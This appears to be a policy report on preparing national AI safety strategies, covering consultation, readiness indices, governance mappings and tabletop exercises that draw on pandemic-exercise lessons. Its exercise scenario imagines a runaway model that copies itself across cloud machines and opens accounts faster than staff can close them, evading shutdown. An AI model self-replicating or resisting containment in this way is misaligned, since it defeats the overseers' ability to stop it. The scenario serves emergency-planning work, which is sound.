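*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025), a report from RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, proposes a different first step. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. It calls for the President of the European Commission to commission an AGI Preparedness Report from a lead author with technical credibility and the highest political standing. A small team of experts would finish the report within about six months, and the lead author would present it to the European Council, where the heads of state and government meet.

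The model is Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. Draghi had been Italy's prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, so heads of government and industry leaders were willing to talk to him. He had 11 expert staff and consulted many outside academics. Negele and colleagues want the new author to have similar access, protection from political and industry pressure, and the freedom to reach uncomfortable conclusions. The author would still hear from member states, companies, labour, security services and civil society, but wouldn't need their agreement on every sentence.

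Negele and colleagues argue that another report is worth writing even though AGI may be close, because Europe may get only a few chances to act, mistakes could cost hundreds of billions of euros, and AGI would affect too many policy areas for separate ministries to handle. The argument is strongest for large investments and much weaker for cheap precautions, such as an emergency contact at each frontier developer, which a government can arrange while the report is still being written.

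### Does wider consultation make a better strategy?

The case for wide consultation is that more people notice more problems, and that people who had a say are more willing to help carry out the plan. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya say that the crowdsourcing and public consultations that preceded Brazil's Internet Bill of Rights strengthened both its adoption and its enforcement. By contrast, Canada's earlier AI bill, which failed, drew criticism for a lack of consultation, as Scassa (2026) recalls in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*.

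Both examples are about whether people accept a policy, but a popular safety strategy can still fail in a crisis. None of the processes described above included a comparison between a strategy written after wide consultation and one written without it. So there is some evidence that consultation wins acceptance, but its effect on safety is unproven. Consultation also has drawbacks, which depend on how a government conducts it.

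One risk is industry capture, in which companies steer a public process towards their own interests. In Canada's consultation on its AI strategy, 35 percent of respondents worked in IT, technology or cybersecurity, according to ISED, the ministry responsible. Baker McKenzie notes that the ministry asked about topics such as commercialisation and scaling up Canadian AI companies. *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* (Attard-Frost, 2026) reports that more than 150 individuals and organisations signed an open letter asking for more time, a more equitable task force and a rewritten survey. According to Scassa, the critics said the task force lacked civil society groups and human rights experts. The critics boycotted the consultation and set up their own, the People's Consultation on AI, which took submissions until March 2026.

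All this shows that companies could have captured the process, but it doesn't prove that they did. Technology workers don't all share their employers' views, and an innovation ministry may favour growth without being lobbied.

The usual safeguard against industry influence is to give the drafting team a clear mandate, transparent procedures and a duty to put the public interest before private gain. Random selection goes further, because companies can't choose who takes part. In 2024 Belgium convened 60 randomly selected citizens to deliberate on AI. The Collective Intelligence Project had a demographically representative group of 1,000 citizens rank statements about AI safety, and they strongly favoured regulated development and less reliance on poorly understood systems. This result is suggestive, though the focus on safety may have influenced their answers. Governments still need developers,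 who know things about their models that nobody else does. It is probably best to question them as witnesses but keep them out of the group that decides what the strategy says.

Wide consultation can also produce wording so vague that nobody objects to it. Almost everyone can support "responsible AI", including people who disagree about whether the state should be able to stop a training run. The remedy is to publish the disagreement, with numbers, and there is some evidence that this helps. ISED put the full data file online, and BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* used it to count how often respondents mentioned each topic and found a divided public. The minister's office didn't say how the government had weighted the responses. Publishing the data let outsiders check the official account, but there's no sign that it changed the strategy. UNESCO's guide to making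 AI policy with stakeholders adds another safeguard by treating a commitment to incorporate participants' feedback as a separate step from consulting them. For a safety strategy, officials could publish each disputed threshold with the competing proposals and the reason for their choice.

Consultation can also be slow. Canada collected submissions in a month but took another three to publish the summary, even though it used AI to sort them. The Southeast Asian report came out almost a year after the first roundtable. Negele and colleagues propose a strong author and a six-month deadline, but their model, Draghi's report, is mixed evidence. It took about a year, and a year after publication the EU had fully implemented only 43 of its 383 recommendations, or 11 percent. Negele and colleagues maintain that it still changed how European institutions discuss and measure competitiveness. A faster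 report leads to faster action only if somebody has the authority and money to carry it out. A government can avoid some of the delay by consulting at length on the lasting parts of the strategy, such as legal powers, and only briefly on the technical annex, which it will soon revise anyway.

Unequal expertise is the hardest problem to fix. A frontier developer can dismiss almost any worry a hospital manager raises about its model as technically naive. Citizens' assemblies deal with this by giving participants expert briefings before they deliberate, and the World Bank's workshop opens with an introduction to AI. Negele and colleagues propose hiring experts for the drafting team, at several times normal EU salaries if necessary. Some would come from frontier AI companies, which would improve the team's knowledge but bring back the risk of capture.

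An easier remedy is to ask people about what they know best. The hospital manager can say that the wards can manage for only two days without their computers, even if she doesn't understand how a model works. If the draft allows a week to restore them, she has found a serious flaw that the developer would probably have missed.

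## Measuring whether a country is ready

The hospital manager's two days without computers are one measurement of a country's readiness, and a readiness assessment gathers many of them. Several organisations have already published assessments covering dozens of countries, and a team short of time will be tempted to look up its own country's score. Whether that helps depends on what the score measures, because "readiness" has three different meanings:

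- **Readiness to adopt AI:** whether the government and the economy have the skills, data and computing power to use AI well.
- **Safety governance:** whether the country has rules and institutions that deal with the risks of AI.
- **Emergency response:** whether officials could notice a severe incident, agree on who is in charge and act in time.

A country can do well in one area of readiness and badly in another. It may have excellent programmers but no rules on AI incidents, or an admired AI law but no staff on duty at weekends.

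### Two tools that mostly measure adoption

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, published its Readiness Assessment Methodology in 2023 to help countries apply its recommendation on the ethics of AI. A team in the country answers a questionnaire on five areas: law and regulation, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology and infrastructure. It also consults people from government, business, universities and civil society. The result is a country report with recommendations, not a ranking. Because the method is based on ethics, its questions cover some safety governance as well as AI adoption, but it isn't designed to test how a country would respond to an emergency.

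The best-known ranking is the Government AI Readiness Index by Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. In the eighth edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) assess 195 countries on 69 indicators, grouped into 14 dimensions and six pillars: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. Earlier editions measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services, while this one measures how far a government can use AI to benefit the public.

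The governance pillar covers rules that protect people's rights and society's interests. The resilience pillar comes closest to emergency response, since it includes monitoring and preparing for new risks to national safety and security. But it also covers the social, economic and environmental strains of widespread AI use, so a drafting team can't learn much from a good resilience score about what would happen in a crisis.

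Egypt's results show that an overall score can hide large differences between pillars. According to Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*, Egypt got a perfect 100 for policy capacity, level with Britain, Serbia and Australia. It got 62.81 for resilience and 57.5 overall, which put it 51st. *Data Critique*, a page on a University of California website, explains that all pillars counted equally in the 2024 edition of the index. If they still do, Egypt averaged only about 46 on the other four.

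Changes in rank are even harder to interpret. Egypt rose 14 places in a year and China rose from 23rd to 8th, but some of that movement may come from the new method, because the 2024 edition used 40 indicators and three pillars to answer a different question. Ranks also changed between two versions of the same edition. *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index* (Cruz, 2025) reported in December that China was sixth, but Oxford Insights replaced that version of the index in January, and China is eighth in the new one. Iida and colleagues think even eighth place understates China's position, because outsiders can see so little of what its government does.

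### The World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries

Other assessments focus on governance. *AGILE Index 2025* (2025), for example, compares AI governance in 40 countries on 43 indicators. Of these assessments, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, is the most relevant to a safety strategy because it deals specifically with frontier AI and includes emergency response.

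Zeng Yi (Renmin University of China and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance) and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (University of Cambridge) led the work. The writing group came from Chinese institutions and the conference's staff. Contributors included people from Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba Cloud, SaferAI and the British Standards Institution. China is one of the countries they assessed, so there is good reason to check the results against the scoring rules, which the appendix gives in full.

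The writing group disclaims any judgement or ranking of countries. It gives no country an overall score, and says that its findings don't extend to countries outside the sample. The 24 countries are 13 high-income ones, eight upper-middle-income ones and three poorer ones (Egypt, Ethiopia and India). The scoring works as follows:

1. Researchers look for public evidence on 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an official channel for reporting AI incidents exists. Laws and institutions count if they were in place on 31 August 2026. Actions, such as penalties and exercises, count if they took place between January 2024 and that date.
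2. They group the answers under 22 secondary indicators, which belong to six dimensions.
3. For each secondary indicator, they place the country in one of five tiers: S (the highest), A, B, C or D. Each tier has its own conditions, and the country gets the highest tier whose conditions it meets.
4. They count Tier S or A as "relatively stable arrangements".

Several minor yes answers can't make up for a missing essential, because researchers don't add up the answers. To reach Tier A for emergency response, a country needs a plan that covers AI and must have held an exercise or handled a real incident. It also needs at least one of an arrangement for coordinating agencies, a review of a past incident, or a record of recovery. Tier S also requires a review or improvement measures, but a country can reach it without ever holding an exercise.

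Rules, duties and reporting channels count only if they explicitly mention AI. A general cybersecurity law therefore does not count, even if it might be useful in a crisis. Directly applicable EU regulations count for France, Germany and Italy. A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched.

The countries did best on institutions and organisation, where 51 percent of the scores were in Tier S or A. The share was 44 percent for risk monitoring and response, 41 percent for international coordination and capacity building, 36 percent for verification and compliance, and 34 percent for technical safety and evaluation. Accountability, which includes responsibility for AI agents, open models and supply chains, came last with 27 percent. High-income countries did better overall than the two poorer groups, which had similar scores.

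Two-thirds of the countries (16 of 24) had stable arrangements for setting standards, and the same number had them for monitoring risks. Only about 40 percent had them for emergency response. On eight of the 22 indicators, the share of countries with stable arrangements was below 30 percent.

| Indicator | Countries in Tier S or A | What Tier A requires |
|---|---|---|
| Control over deployment | 5 of 24 | An approval scheme, or compulsory safeguards with published tests; a way to suspend or withdraw systems; at least one actual intervention |
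| Data, supply chains and open models | 5 of 24 | Rules on training data; action or guidance from the data-protection authority; rules on supply chains or open models; an investigation |
| Incident reporting | 6 of 24 | An official channel, a legal duty to report and a published record of a specific incident |
| Registering and auditing AI systems | 6 of 24 | A public register and an audit or inspection |
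| Division of responsibility | About a quarter | Legal duties for at least four of five roles, from developer to regulator, with enforcement or formal guidance |
| The government's own resources | 7 of 24 | A permanent body or post; binding rules on government use of AI; funding, a register of uses, staff training or an audit |
| Sharing information and exercises across borders | 7 of 24 | A multinational exercise involving AI, and a sharing agreement or joint warning |
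| Cross-border enforcement | Fewer than 30 percent | A joint investigation or similar cooperation; a ruling on a foreign provider; a way to handle disputes or review foreign services |

Many of these arrangements depend on someone having acted, for example by suspending a product or running an exercise with a neighbouring country. A ministry can publish a standard or a risk report largely alone, which may be why standards and risk reports are more common. The rules also penalise countries that have had no reason to act. A government with a sound power to withdraw AI systems can't get above Tier B on deployment control until it has intervened at least once.

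### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most governments that draft a safety strategy will have no frontier developer on their territory. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a working paper by Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (August 2026), covers the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions in this position, including Britain, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. It records individual provisions, meaning passages in a law, guideline or strategy that require or recommend an action, and gives no scores.

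Five researchers searched official sources in June and July 2026 and used an eight-step test to decide whether each document dealt with general-purpose AI. They extracted every section of the qualifying documents that covered one of four subjects: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. An AI model helped with much of the extraction. For each section, the researchers coded who bears the duty, how firmly the duty is worded, and what legal force it has. If a completed search found nothing on a subject, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts then checked the results, through interviews for Canada, Chile and Japan and in writing for the rest.

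The researchers found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85 of the provisions, or 22 percent, were in binding law, and the EU and Brazil had more than half of those. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no binding provision of their own, though EU law applies in two of them, France and Germany.

They also counted 144 public bodies with a role in governing AI. Governments had created 31 of these for AI. The other 113, nearly four in five, existed before they began working on AI; 84 have since received a formal AI mandate, and 29 deal with AI without one. Using older bodies can help in a crisis, because an established regulator has staff, working contacts and licences it can revoke. But its powers may not reach every organisation involved. A financial regulator, for example, can give orders only to financial firms. Of the 31 bodies created for AI, only four have enforcement powers, and one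 of those four exists only in a Kenyan bill.

The weakest point is model testing. According to the abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. But the paper itself also lists Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as a binding evaluation provision that reaches developers, which makes South Korea the only possible exception in the sample. Even the EU doesn't require developers to use an outside tester. Britain's AI Security Institute has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit.

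Thirteen countries appear in both studies, but the results look very different. In the World Internet Conference assessment, more than half of the countries had stable arrangements for laws, policies and ethical rules. In the mapping, half of the jurisdictions had no binding provision of their own. The samples explain part of the difference, since only the conference's includes the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues also leave rules on AI in general out of the mapping. Under the conference's scoring rules, a bill that a government has submitted to parliament counts towards Tier A, so a country with such a bill and one official investigation of an AI product would qualify even if it had no AI law in force.

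### A country that passes on paper

Suppose a country has worked hard on its AI governance and published everything. The table shows how four of its arrangements score under the conference's rules, and how they would fare in the runaway-model scenario, in which a foreign model reaches a local cloud provider's computers late on a Friday night.

| What the country has published | Tier | What happens on Friday night |
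|---|---|---|
| An emergency plan covering AI, a coordination procedure, an exercise about a faked election video, and a list of improvements made afterwards | S for emergency response | The plan puts the national AI council in charge. The council meets once a month and has no duty officer. |
| An online form for incidents, a legal duty on companies that offer AI services in the country, and a report on one case | A for incident reporting | The developer doesn't offer the model in the country, so it has no duty to report. The cloud provider fills in the form, which nobody reads until Monday. |
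| An approval scheme for high-risk AI, a power to withdraw approved products, and one suspended chatbot | A for deployment control | Nobody ever applied for approval of the escaped model, so there is nothing to withdraw. The regulator has no power over the cloud provider. |
| A monitoring office, an annual risk report and a warning about voice-cloning fraud | A for risk monitoring | The office reads research papers and news reports. It has no view of activity on the cloud provider's computers. |

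This country would rank among the best in the sample. Only five of the 24 real countries reached Tier S or A on deployment control, and only six did on incident reporting. The researchers would have scored it correctly, since every document exists and meets the conditions.

A lawyer could have found two of the faults by checking whom the reporting duty and the withdrawal power cover. But no published document would mention the unread form or the missing duty officer. The exercise didn't reveal them either, because officials had practised responding to a faked video during office hours.

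### What published documents can show

Documents are cheap to collect and can be compared between countries, and anyone can check the result. They are also good evidence of legal powers, so a policy gap analysis can start with a country's statutes. But the drafting team also has to read general laws on emergencies, telecommunications and computer crime, which both studies largely leave out.

Documents are much weaker evidence that a country could act. Schwab and colleagues record the powers each body has on paper, but not whether it has the staff, budget or skills to use them. Even on paper, important details are often missing. Of the 127 prohibitions they found, 56 percent don't specify who would notice a breach.

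The covid pandemic showed that a government can't count on a high preparedness score to protect it. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which relied on public information, ranked the United States first and Britain second for preparedness. By the spring of 2021 both had recorded more covid deaths per person than most other rich countries. Many things affect a death toll, including political decisions and the population's age, so the deaths don't prove that the index measured preparedness badly.

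Documents can also make a country look weaker than it is. The mapping shows no binding law on general-purpose AI in Japan, but an expert there told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, the central bank's guidance is formally soft law, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence. Both studies also exclude defence, so they miss military and intelligence capacity. In some countries, an intelligence agency might be the first to notice a runaway model, and its plans would be secret.

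When a score is low, the team should therefore look for informal or secret arrangements before concluding that the country has none. It can use high scores to decide which arrangements to test first, because officials will rely on those.

### Interviews, audits and drills

Interviews reveal how people treat a rule in practice. In Chile and Canada, reading the text alone would have been misleading. An expert in Chile told Schwab and colleagues that the consumer agency had issued only a recommendation on AI transparency, which industry at first resisted. Yet chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI. In Canada, by contrast, the interviewee said the voluntary code had little influence because the major frontier developers hadn't signed it.

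Interviewing junior staff as well as senior officials is important because the officials may describe the system as they designed it. ITIF's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) similarly examines how public servants use AI in their everyday work, on the grounds that a written strategy doesn't automatically change practice. A safety team could ask night-shift staff what they would do if a cloud provider called. Their answers would only be predictions, which may be poor if the staff have never faced an emergency.

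Audits rely on records instead of these accounts. An auditor can check how many of an institute's posts are filled, whether its contract with an outside laboratory is still valid, and whether anyone made the improvements promised after the last incident. The auditor needs access to confidential files and enough independence to report bad news. A government can do much of the auditing itself, as Britain did for emergencies in general with its National Capabilities Assessment, or invite outsiders, as countries do in the WHO's evaluations. An audit can confirm that a duty officer is on the rota, but it can't show whether she would know what to do in an incident.

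In a drill, unlike in a tabletop exercise, people actually perform a task under test conditions while an observer measures how well they do it. Drills give the most direct evidence of the three, but each covers only a narrow task, and a team that knows the date can prepare. Unannounced drills are better, as long as someone has arranged in advance to stop them from setting off a real response.

Interviews, audits and drills can all test the same arrangement, such as the invented country's incident form. An interviewer would ask who reads the reports and what happens when that person is on holiday. An auditor would pull the last twenty reports and note how long each took to get an answer. In a drill, the cloud provider would submit a test report at eleven on a Friday night, and an observer would time how long it took to reach someone with authority to act.

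The test might take a few days of work, so even a small government could repeat it for each arrangement its draft strategy depends on. The government should record the results as times and names instead of tiers. A result such as "reached the wrong ministry after sixty hours" shows the drafters what to fix, and they can repeat the drill afterwards to check whether the fix worked.

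## What a tabletop exercise can and cannot show

The Friday-night drill shows how long a report takes to reach someone with authority, but not what that person would decide, whom they would ask first, or whether the draft strategy gives them the power to act. A tabletop exercise lets a government explore these questions in a few hours without touching real systems. But finding a flaw this way improves the strategy only if several other conditions are met.

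### Seven kinds of exercise

The US federal government's standard method for planning exercises, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), distinguishes seven types. People only talk in four of them (seminars, workshops, tabletop exercises and games) and respond in real time in the other three (drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises). The table adds an AI example for each type.

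| Type | What happens | Example for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Experts present a plan or a law, with little discussion | The AI security institute explains to ministries how it tests models |
| Workshop | A group produces a document together | Ministries and cloud providers write a shutdown procedure |
| Tabletop exercise | Players discuss how they would respond to a scenario | Officials talk through the escape of a frontier model |
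| Game | Players make moves under set rules, and each move has consequences | One team tries to contain the model while another plays the model |
| Drill | One organisation performs one task against a standard | A cloud provider suspends a test account within 30 minutes |
| Functional exercise | Staff manage a response in real time but only simulate moving people and equipment | The crisis centre handles a fictional incident overnight |
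| Full-scale exercise | Several organisations respond in real time with real people and equipment | Hospitals switch to paper while engineers isolate a data centre |

The right type of exercise depends on what the government is unsure about. If officials haven't read the draft strategy, a seminar is enough. If they have read it but don't know whether the agencies' roles fit together, they need a tabletop exercise. A tabletop exercise can't show whether an engineer could isolate a data centre within an hour, because the player only has to say it has been done.

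A full-scale exercise can show some of what a tabletop exercise cannot, but it is expensive. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), notes that it usually needs a large site, close attention to logistics and safety monitoring. HSEEP therefore recommends a series of exercises over several years, each building on the one before. A cheap discussion can then expose unclear responsibilities before anyone pays for a full-scale exercise.

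In most tabletop exercises, the organisers write the events in advance, so the players' decisions have little effect on what happens next. This works for a flood, but less well for an AI model that might respond to attempts to shut it down. A government that wants to test containment needs somebody to play the model, as in a competitive wargame, where opposing sides can react to each other.

Games can also address broader questions. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game about how national leaders behave towards other states as their countries develop and adopt AGI. Such a game may inform foreign policy, but it wouldn't show whether a ministry's emergency plan works.

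### How to design a tabletop exercise

HSEEP works best when a government already has a plan to test. The "Day After" method, from RAND, an American research organisation, is better suited to problems that nobody has a plan for yet. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) used it to explore the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War. More than 200 participants from government, Congress, the military, the press and policy research took part in four series of exercises. Each series began with the use of nuclear weapons somewhere in the world and ended with a report setting out the choices for a hypothetical president.

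The name comes from starting the discussion after disaster has struck. In the classic version, players end by returning to the present and discussing what they could do now to be better prepared. RAND later applied the method to attacks on information systems, and its *Strategic Information Warfare* describes how people from the telecommunications and information systems industries played alongside senior security officials. This is a useful precedent for AI, where companies hold much of the knowledge. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) has since adapted the method for crises caused by advanced AI.

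Designers decide what they want to find out before they write the scenario. Under the US Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP), objectives should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. In its example, city staff must issue a public alert within 15 minutes of learning about a chemical spill. Smith and colleagues at RAND instead ask what players struggled to understand, what capabilities they wished they had, and which response plans need writing. A government with a draft strategy should usually choose measurable objectives, because it wants to know whether the draft works, while one starting from nothing will learn more from open questions like RAND's.

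**Players and roles.** Smith and colleagues use 10 to 16 players, who act as the cabinet-level committee that advises the US president on national security. Each player represents the interests of an assigned office but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has held it. Smaller groups can work too, and the National AI Centre's *Test your scenario* (2026), an Australian government guide for businesses and other organisations, recommends three to five people. For a national strategy, the players should include everyone who has to make a decision under the draft. If a frontier developer refuses to come, an official can play its role, but the report on the exercise should mark that player's answers as guesses.

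The scenario has to be plausible and challenging, with enough technical detail that players don't spend the session arguing about what happened. HSEEP recommends that designers set the objectives first and then choose events that test them. This prevents the common mistake of picking an exciting story and looking for its lessons afterwards.

A turn is a period in which players discuss the situation at one point in the story. Injects are new information that forces a decision. Smith and colleagues fit two turns into two hours, set about a week apart in the story, and players don't have to prepare. The Australian guide devotes half of its 60-minute exercise to injects and discussion of them.

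The facilitator keeps the discussion on the objectives and makes sure everyone contributes. In RAND's exercise, the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, so she can press for an answer while staying in role. If a player says "We would check the policy", the Australian guide recommends asking which policy, who owns it and where it is recorded. Both the guide and HSEEP say players should know that nobody will blame them for a bad decision.

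The facilitator can't both run the discussion and record it properly, so RAND uses dedicated note-takers. HSEEP also provides for evaluators who know the subject and work from a guide that lists the tasks to watch for. The evaluators compare what players did with what they were supposed to do under the plan.

Players hold a debrief straight after the exercise, while they still remember it, to discuss what went well and badly. The facilitators and evaluators then meet separately to compare notes.

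The evaluators look for the underlying cause of each problem and draft an after-action report. Senior officials review the draft and agree on an improvement plan, which lists corrective actions, each with an owner and a deadline. Somebody then tracks the actions until they are complete.

If these actions are badly worded, an organisation can complete them without fixing the problem. In HSEEP's example, a city responds to confusion about roles in chemical spills by planning a seminar, with deadlines for finalising the plans and the list of invitees. The city could meet both deadlines without reducing the confusion. A better action would require each organisation to state its role correctly in a test three months later.

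### A two-turn exercise on a runaway model

Suppose a draft strategy puts the interior ministry in charge of serious AI incidents and lets it order a cloud provider to suspend a customer. The organisers of a tabletop exercise want to know whether players using only the draft can reach, within an hour, a lawful decision to stop a runaway model. The players represent the interior and health ministries, the cyber agency, the AI security institute, the government's lawyers and the cloud provider.

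The first turn is set at eleven on a Friday night. The provider reports that a customer's account is copying a large AI model from machine to machine and opening new accounts to pay for more machines. Nobody knows whose model it is. Players have 40 minutes to agree who is in charge, what they need to find out, and whether to suspend the accounts.

The second turn begins with an inject. HSEEP uses a standard form to list injects in exercises that involve real action, but the same fields work for a discussion.

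| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time in the story | Saturday, 3 a.m. |
| From | The cloud provider's operations manager |
| To | The interior ministry |
| Message | The model is opening accounts faster than we can close them. We can stop it here only by shutting down the whole data centre, which holds the records of 14 hospitals. Restoring them will take four days. We need a signed order by 4 a.m. |
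| Expected response | The ministry signs or refuses, and states which legal power it is using |
| Objective | Find out whether the draft lets a named person order a shutdown at night |

The hospitals can manage with paper records for two days. If the ministry signs, they face two more days without a workable system. If it refuses, the model may spread to other countries, where the ministry has no authority.

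Neither choice is clearly right, and the organisers don't need players to find the best one. The note-taker records who decided, how long it took, which clause they relied on, and which of their questions nobody could answer. The draft covers only suspending a customer, so the lawyer should object to using it to close a data centre. If nobody notices this gap, that belongs in the report too.

Afterwards, the facilitator can add the last step of the Day After method by asking what would have made the decision easier. Players might suggest concrete additions to the strategy, such as a broader legal power or a contract that requires the provider to keep hospital records in a separate location.

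### Do exercises improve strategies?

The argument that tabletop exercises make a country safer has five premises: the scenario calls for functions that a real crisis would need, players act as they would in office, the record captures what happened, somebody acts on the findings, and the gains last until the crisis comes. If any of them fails, an exercise can go smoothly and leave the country no safer.

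Research on health-emergency exercises is only a limited test of this argument. Most studies measure what participants know, or how confident they feel, shortly before and after the exercise. They often lack a comparison group and rarely follow participants into a real emergency. Greater confidence is good if people have learned something, but it can also mean the exercise was too easy. Even comparing hospitals that hold exercises with those that don't could mislead, since well-run hospitals probably hold more exercises.

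Two national exercises offer a tougher test because a real pandemic followed soon after. Britain held Exercise Cygnus in October 2016, and the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion from January to August 2019. Both were much larger than a tabletop exercise, so they provide little evidence about whether a two-hour tabletop exercise is enough. But their findings had to go through the same steps before they could improve anything.

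The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) describes Cygnus as a three-day exercise built around four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis centre. More than 950 people took part, from 13 government departments, the health service, local emergency partnerships and six prisons.

### Choosing the right functions

Cygnus was about influenza, which dominated the pandemic planning behind Britain's risk register. Its scenario began in the seventh week of the outbreak, with up to half the population affected and 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths, so participants could not practise stopping the virus early. According to Hallett, none of the four UK nations had ever held an exercise on a pandemic-scale outbreak of a new infectious disease. So before Covid, nobody had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or lockdowns.

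Cygnus was useful even though it used the wrong virus. It showed that hospitals and social care couldn't expand quickly enough, and that care homes would need a lot of support if hospitals discharged patients into them. Both were serious problems in 2020. Crimson Contagion also used influenza, in a scenario with 110 million Americans ill and 586,000 dead. The department's draft report, from October 2019, described confusion over which federal agency was in charge, too little money, and difficulty supplying protective equipment, all of which recurred within months.

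An exercise on the wrong threat can still test some of the right functions, but only those that the real crisis also requires. Designers can check this in advance by listing every function in the draft strategy and noting which scenarios would require it. For example, a government that only practises limiting the damage from an AI incident won't find out whether it can contain one.

Hallett also recommends having outside experts from several fields challenge the design. Such experts might have asked what would happen if the next pandemic wasn't influenza. She found that planners of British exercises rarely, if ever, asked such "what if" questions.

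### How players behave

Players in an exercise know that nobody will die and that they won't have to defend their decisions in court. The rule against blame encourages them to be honest about gaps in the plan, but it also reduces the fear of blame, which is one of the main reasons officials delay in a real emergency. A minister who closes the data centre in eight minutes during an exercise may take six hours when real patients are at risk.

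The players in a tabletop exercise often aren't the people who would hold those roles in real life. Smith and colleagues choose players for their careers and knowledge, and Millot and colleagues included journalists. Such groups are good at producing options that officials haven't considered, but their decisions are weak evidence of what a particular government would do.

Cygnus offers some support for this premise. Participants relied on their memories of the 2009 swine flu pandemic instead of consulting the plans. They would plausibly have done the same in a real crisis, and reading the plans could not have revealed this. Exercises may therefore be better at exposing habits, such as whom people call first, than at predicting hard choices under pressure. Both kinds of evidence are stronger when the real officeholders take part and work from their real documents.

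Players can also represent only the organisations that take part. Just eight of 42 local resilience forums, which coordinate emergency services and councils, took part in Cygnus, so the organisers could learn little about how the others would have coped.

### What ends up in the report

This premise held for Cygnus. The report listed 22 detailed lessons and clearly warned that Britain's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic.

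Evaluators tend to record what the designers of an exercise asked them to look for, so the record can have gaps. Two experts on health inequality examined material from 12 British exercises for the Inquiry and found no mention of the particular needs of vulnerable people. An evaluation guide for an AI exercise could have a similar gap, for example if it tracked decisions in the capital but not what happened to patients.

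A bigger problem was that the warning didn't reach enough people. When a committee of the National Security Council discussed pandemic planning in February 2017, nobody mentioned the main conclusion of Cygnus. The local councils' association obtained the report only after another organisation went to court in 2020. Private care home providers and the nurses' professional body couldn't learn from it either. In the United States, the public found out about Crimson Contagion when the *New York Times* reported on its draft report in March 2020, after the pandemic had begun.

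An AI exercise will involve even more secrets, including weaknesses in hospitals and in companies' models. One solution is to write two versions of the report, so that a hospital can learn that restoring its records would take four days without reading how an attacker might get in.

### Who acts on the findings

After Cygnus, the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board in March 2017. The February meeting had agreed to consider asking non-essential workers to stay at home, to plan for different kinds of pandemic, and to look at more radical ways of controlling transmission. By April, the board's work plan no longer included any of the three.

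The rest of the work fell behind. In August 2017 a senior official warned of a lack of resources. The deadline of early 2018 slipped by a year, and from November 2018 to November 2019 the board didn't meet. Many of the staff had moved to Operation Yellowhammer, the planning for leaving the European Union without a deal. By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete.

Yellowhammer doesn't fully excuse the board, which Hallett concludes would have missed its deadline anyway. She cites evidence that at least 32 emergencies had forced officials to reorder their priorities since 2009. But two former ministers told the Inquiry that Yellowhammer helped with Covid, because it had added about 15,000 staff whom the government could redeploy and had improved its knowledge of supply chains. Preparing for a different emergency may have done more good than the unfinished response to a pandemic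 exercise.

The board did complete some tasks, including a draft bill on emergency powers and part of the work on managing large numbers of deaths. Unlike a bill, which takes lawyers and time, extra capacity in social care needs money every year. Governments are probably more likely to act on findings that cost little, so the exercise team should estimate the cost of the expensive ones and send them to the finance ministry before the budget is set.

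The exercise may have done some harm. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that hearing about Cygnus and the board had reassured him that everything was under control. An exercise that finds serious problems can make a minister less worried, because he hears that officials are dealing with them.

Hallett still thinks that major exercises are worth their cost. She believes that Britain would have been far better prepared for Covid if it had acted on the lessons of past exercises. She heard a great deal of evidence and her judgement is reasonable, though nobody can measure how many deaths acting on those lessons would have prevented. She recommends a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, a published report within three months of every civil emergency exercise, and an action plan within six months, with exceptions for national security. In a June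 2025 update, the UK Government (2025) marked her recommendation on regular resilience reports as closed, but not those on exercises.

For an AI strategy, six months is too long. A team that tests its draft in the exercise can change the relevant clauses within weeks. This avoids one of the problems with Cygnus, where the people who learned the lessons had to persuade a separate board to act on them. Testing the draft doesn't help with findings that need new staff or equipment, which remain as vulnerable to the next emergency as they were in 2017.

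### How long the gains last

British exercises between 2003 and 2016 repeatedly found the same problems with testing, contact tracing, isolation, border controls and hospital capacity. Hallett blames this partly on the loss of institutional memory. Officials and ministers change jobs, and their successors may not know that a report exists. She proposes a national online archive of exercise reports and emergency plans, which would help as long as new officials have a reason to look at it.

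South Korea made more lasting changes after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease. It built isolation rooms and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly, and the laboratories were still there in January 2020. South Korea was responding to real deaths, which create more political pressure than any exercise, so other countries can't expect the same effort after a fictional crisis. But its experience suggests turning the lessons of an exercise into laws, contracts and equipment instead of relying on people to remember them.

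Lessons from an AI exercise can soon go out of date, even if they are well preserved. Hallett's three-year interval suits a national pandemic exercise, but an AI strategy would need short tabletop exercises much more often, perhaps two or three a year, and a larger one after any major change in model capabilities.

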